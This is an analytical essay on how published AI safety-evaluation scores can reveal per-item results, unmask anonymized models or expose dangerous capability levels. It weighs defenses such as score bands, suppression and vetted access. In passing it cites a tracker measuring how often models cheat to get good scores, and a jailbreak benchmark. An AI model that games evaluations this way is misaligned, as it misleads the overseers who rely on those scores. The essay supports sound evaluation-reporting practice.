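The last row matters even if a reader could reconstruct everything. Learning that the model failed item 37 would be useful to the people who wrote the test, or to another developer who uses it, but not to someone who has never seen the item.

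### More breakdowns and more models

A second breakdown of the same run adds equations about the same hidden results. Shmatikov gives an example with four yes-or-no values and three sums:

x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

The last two equations make x and y equal. If both were 1, the first sum would be at least 2, so both are 0, and w and z are 1. If x, y, w and z were test items, a reader could work out all four results from three overlapping scores, even though none was 0 or 100 percent.

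Something similar could happen with Anthropic's DNA design test, which scored Mythos 5.1 on five criteria for each of ten pathogens, giving 50 results. Readers already know that the model met all five criteria for one pathogen and two of the criteria for all ten. If Anthropic had also reported that the model met each of the other three criteria for only one pathogen, it would have to be the same pathogen each time. Readers could then work out all 50 results, except for which pathogen it was.

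Breaking down 100 results by a few unrelated categories would reveal much less. If the results were like coin tosses, the first breakdown into six groups of these sizes would provide about 18 bits, and each further one about 14, because the overall total would already be known. A reader would need at least seven breakdowns to determine all 100 results, and would also have to know which items belong to which groups. A single result can be revealed with far fewer breakdowns if two groups are identical except for one item.

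Shmatikov also presents a theorem that a developer could use as a check. For each item, the developer looks for another item with the opposite result that belongs to exactly the same published groups. Swapping the two results would leave every published total unchanged, so if every item has such a partner, readers can't determine any single result from the totals. The invented table meets this condition because every subtask contains at least one pass and one failure. A further breakdown by difficulty or question format might leave some items without a partner. Those items are not necessarily exposed, but the developer should look at them more closely.

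Publishing another model's scores on the same test doesn't create this problem. The second model has its own 100 results, so its six scores are equations in 100 new unknowns. They may show which subtasks are hard and can reveal the size of a set, as in the example with 43 and 50 percent. But a reader can't deduce anything certain about the first model's results from them unless the developer also publishes a joint figure, such as the number of items both models passed.

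### Naming an unnamed model

More tests and more models do help someone trying to identify an unnamed model. If two models are equally capable and their results are independent, the chance that they get the same total on the invented test is about one in 17, so a matching total is weak evidence. The chance that they match on all six subtasks is about one in 94,000. If a company reports an unnamed model's scores and later prints the same six numbers under the model's name, a reader can be fairly sure that both sets come from the same run.

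A new run of the same model would give slightly different numbers, so the reader would have to look for the closest profile instead. In this example, Model P is the model from the invented table:

| Subtask | Items | Unnamed model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 25 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| E | 12 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| F | 18 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
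| Total | 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 |

The totals don't help, because P and Q both scored 62. On the subtasks, the unnamed model differs from P by 5 items and from Q by 21. P is clearly the better match, but the table doesn't rule out Q. If every result varied like an independent coin toss, two runs of the same model would show a gap as large as Q's about 9 percent of the time. Real models tend to pass the same items each time, so a gap this large is probably rarer than that, which makes it stronger evidence against Q. The unnamed model may also be neither P nor Q.

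The attacker needs public scores from the same test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one source of them, a tracker from the startup Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. On the benchmark that measures how often models cheat to get a good score, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9 percent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8 percent. If another report used the tracker's data and gave 62.8 percent for an unnamed model, readers would suspect Gemini 3.8 Flash. A score of 4.1 percent would leave at least two candidates, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had that score.

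Government testers have published tables of this kind. In May 2024 AISI, the UK government's AI testing institute, reported results for five publicly available models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers therefore knew that the five were among the few leading models of the time. Many of the tests were private, including more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, so outsiders couldn't run them on named models and compare the scores. Any public hacking exercises in the set would have done less to protect the models' identities.

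When the public can talk to an unnamed model, there are easier ways to identify it than comparing scores. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from anonymous models, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 private models from 10 providers by asking them who they were. The method failed on another 14. *InterPol* (2026) trains a program to recognize models from the text of their answers. Neither method works on a model that only its developer can use, and in that case the scores may be the best evidence an outsider has.

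### Item wording, methods and names

Scores can reveal a little about a test's methods, though not the wording of its items. Gray Swan's tracker gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. With one attempt per scenario, a single case of cheating would give a rate of 4 percent, so if each attempt counts as either cheating or not cheating, there must have been at least five attempts per scenario.

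The words around the numbers usually reveal more than the numbers do. "Subtask C: 4 of 10" means nothing to someone planning an attack, but the same score under the heading "evading the checks of DNA suppliers" shows which step the developer tested and how well the model did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an association of AI developers, recommends naming a test's general field but lets developers keep the specific sub-field private, depending on the results. McCaslin and colleagues want each evaluation's description to include the capability it measures, the kind of attacker the developer has in mind and the kind of misuse. Replacing the headings with letters would fail their standard and leave readers unable to tell whether the test was relevant.

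Scores that seem harmless can reveal confidential details when readers combine them with outside information. If the test items come from a public question bank, readers can run them on the released model and see the result for each item. Outside information can also help identify people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used AI agents with internet access to identify participants in Anthropic Interviewer, an interview project, from their conversations. They worked from text rather than scores, but an audit report that quotes its expert testers contains the same kind of text.

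### When the score itself is the danger

Sometimes a developer wants to hide only the score and doesn't care whether the results on individual items are revealed. If a model passed 9 of 10 items on evading DNA suppliers' checks, a would-be attacker who saw that score would learn that the model is worth trying. A score of 8 or 10 would have the same effect.

Differential privacy was designed to protect single records, not a score that describes all of them together. If the developer added noise to C with a privacy-loss budget of 1, the published count would be within one item of the truth about four times in five, so readers would still learn roughly how well the model did. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) gives the same warning about data analysis in general: properties of a whole dataset can reveal trade secrets even if the publisher uses differential privacy.

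The developer could try to protect all ten results as a group by reducing the budget per item to 0.1. The noise would then average about ten items, as many as the subtask contains. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) notes that group protection generally leaves useful statistics only if the group is small compared with the whole dataset. It instead uses a framework that treats a property of the whole dataset as the secret.

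Withholding a score can also reveal it. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, a database holds three secret numbers and refuses any query whose answer would reveal one of them. It answers that their sum is 15, then refuses to give the largest. It would refuse only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals them all. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* also treats refusals as a source of disclosure.

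The Frontier Model Forum's guidance carries the same risk, because its recommendations on what to publish depend on the results. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish little beyond the overall risk level. Suppose C and E are the two sensitive subtasks in the invented test, and readers know that the developer withholds a sensitive score only if it is 40 percent or higher. C must then have at least 4 passes and E at least 5. Since the two have 10 passes between them, only two of the 11 tables still fit, one with 4 passes for C and the other with 5.

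A developer can prevent this by deciding what to withhold before it sees any results. Shmatikov describes the principle, called simulatable auditing, that a refusal reveals nothing new if an outsider could have predicted it from public information. Under a fixed rule, though, the developer will sometimes withhold harmless scores or publish alarming ones. The Forum has good reason to be more flexible, because nobody can know in advance which test will expose a weakness attackers could use. But readers may assume the worst about any gap. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), which argues for publishing analyses of how attackers might target a product, warns that leaving out a threat the provider has already dealt with will look like a danger to the public.

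### What each defense costs the reader

Readers of an audit report usually want to know whether the scores support the developer's conclusion about risk, and every defense against reconstruction removes some of the evidence they need to judge that. Census tables have many uses, so an agency has to guess which details people need. An audit report has a narrower purpose, so a developer can look for a defense that keeps the main evidence.

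**Score bands.** In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60 percent as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A developer could publish only whether each subtask falls below that line. In the invented table, C and E would be below it, and the other four at or above it. If the exact total of 62 is also published, 10,079 tables remain possible. Readers still get the comparison that the conclusion depends on, but they can't see how close each score was to the line. B passed 9 of 15 items, exactly 60 percent, so one more failure would have put it in the lower band. With so few items, its margin of error runs from about 36 to 80 percent. Bands also don't help if revealing which band a subtask falls in is itself dangerous.

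Complementary suppression, here withholding E as well as C, removes the scores for 22 of the 100 items. E is the best choice because it is the smallest of the other subtasks, and withholding it is enough to leave C anywhere from 0 to 10. Withholding A instead would hide the score for A's 20 items without making C any more uncertain. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a paper on databases with access controls, sets a stricter standard called "full deniability", which means that no information about the hidden data leaks. The invented table doesn't meet it, because C and E have only 10 passes between them and readers can therefore tell that E is not 11 or 12. The protection also fails if the developer or an outside tester later publishes the same run's score on E.

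**Fewer breakdowns.** If the developer publishes only the total, the score on C could be anything from 0 to 10, since a model that passed every item in C and 52 of the other 90 would also score 62 percent. If C is the step that matters most for causing harm, the total is almost worthless as evidence of safety. Existing guidance nevertheless leans toward publishing aggregate results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how easily people can get around models' safeguards, recommends against complete openness by default but lists aggregate results among the things that public reports may include. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies. The public report presents aggregated results from more than 30 models to illustrate trends, according to techUK's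 *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregated results are reasonable for describing the field, but readers can't use them to check a claim about one model.

**Fuller access for vetted readers.** A developer can publish the coarse version and show the complete table to outsiders it trusts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several versions of each audit report. The unredacted version should let other auditors repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. Government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the company could publish a summary that the auditor has stated is fair. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) agrees that internal results help outside evaluators check a company's safety claims, but lists added security risk and work as drawbacks. It expects companies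 that worry most about leaks to share only high-level information.

This approach gives public readers most of the protection of a full review, but they have to trust the reviewer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information and access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. It also disclosed that the companies could redact or anonymize any nonpublic information about themselves, and that it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant. Any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons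 between companies.

A reader of the invented report would learn from such a statement that the reviewer judged the missing score not to change the conclusion. The reader could not check that judgment, so the reviewer's independence matters a great deal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control in October 2026 over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval rights over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

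If the developer's only secret is the score on C, withholding E as well is the defense that removes the least information, and a reviewer's statement about both scores would restore some of what readers lose. If the developer needs to hide how dangerous the model is at C, the only defense that comes close to working is withholding the score under a rule fixed in advance, with vetted access for those who need it. In either case, the reviewer could also run a check that needs no judgment. Using only the public version, the reviewer would subtract the printed scores from the total, look for scores of 0 or 100 percent, and search for the other tables that fit, as the Census Bureau did with its integer programs. For six subtasks this takes minutes, even if the reviewer includes the developer's earlier reports on the same test run.
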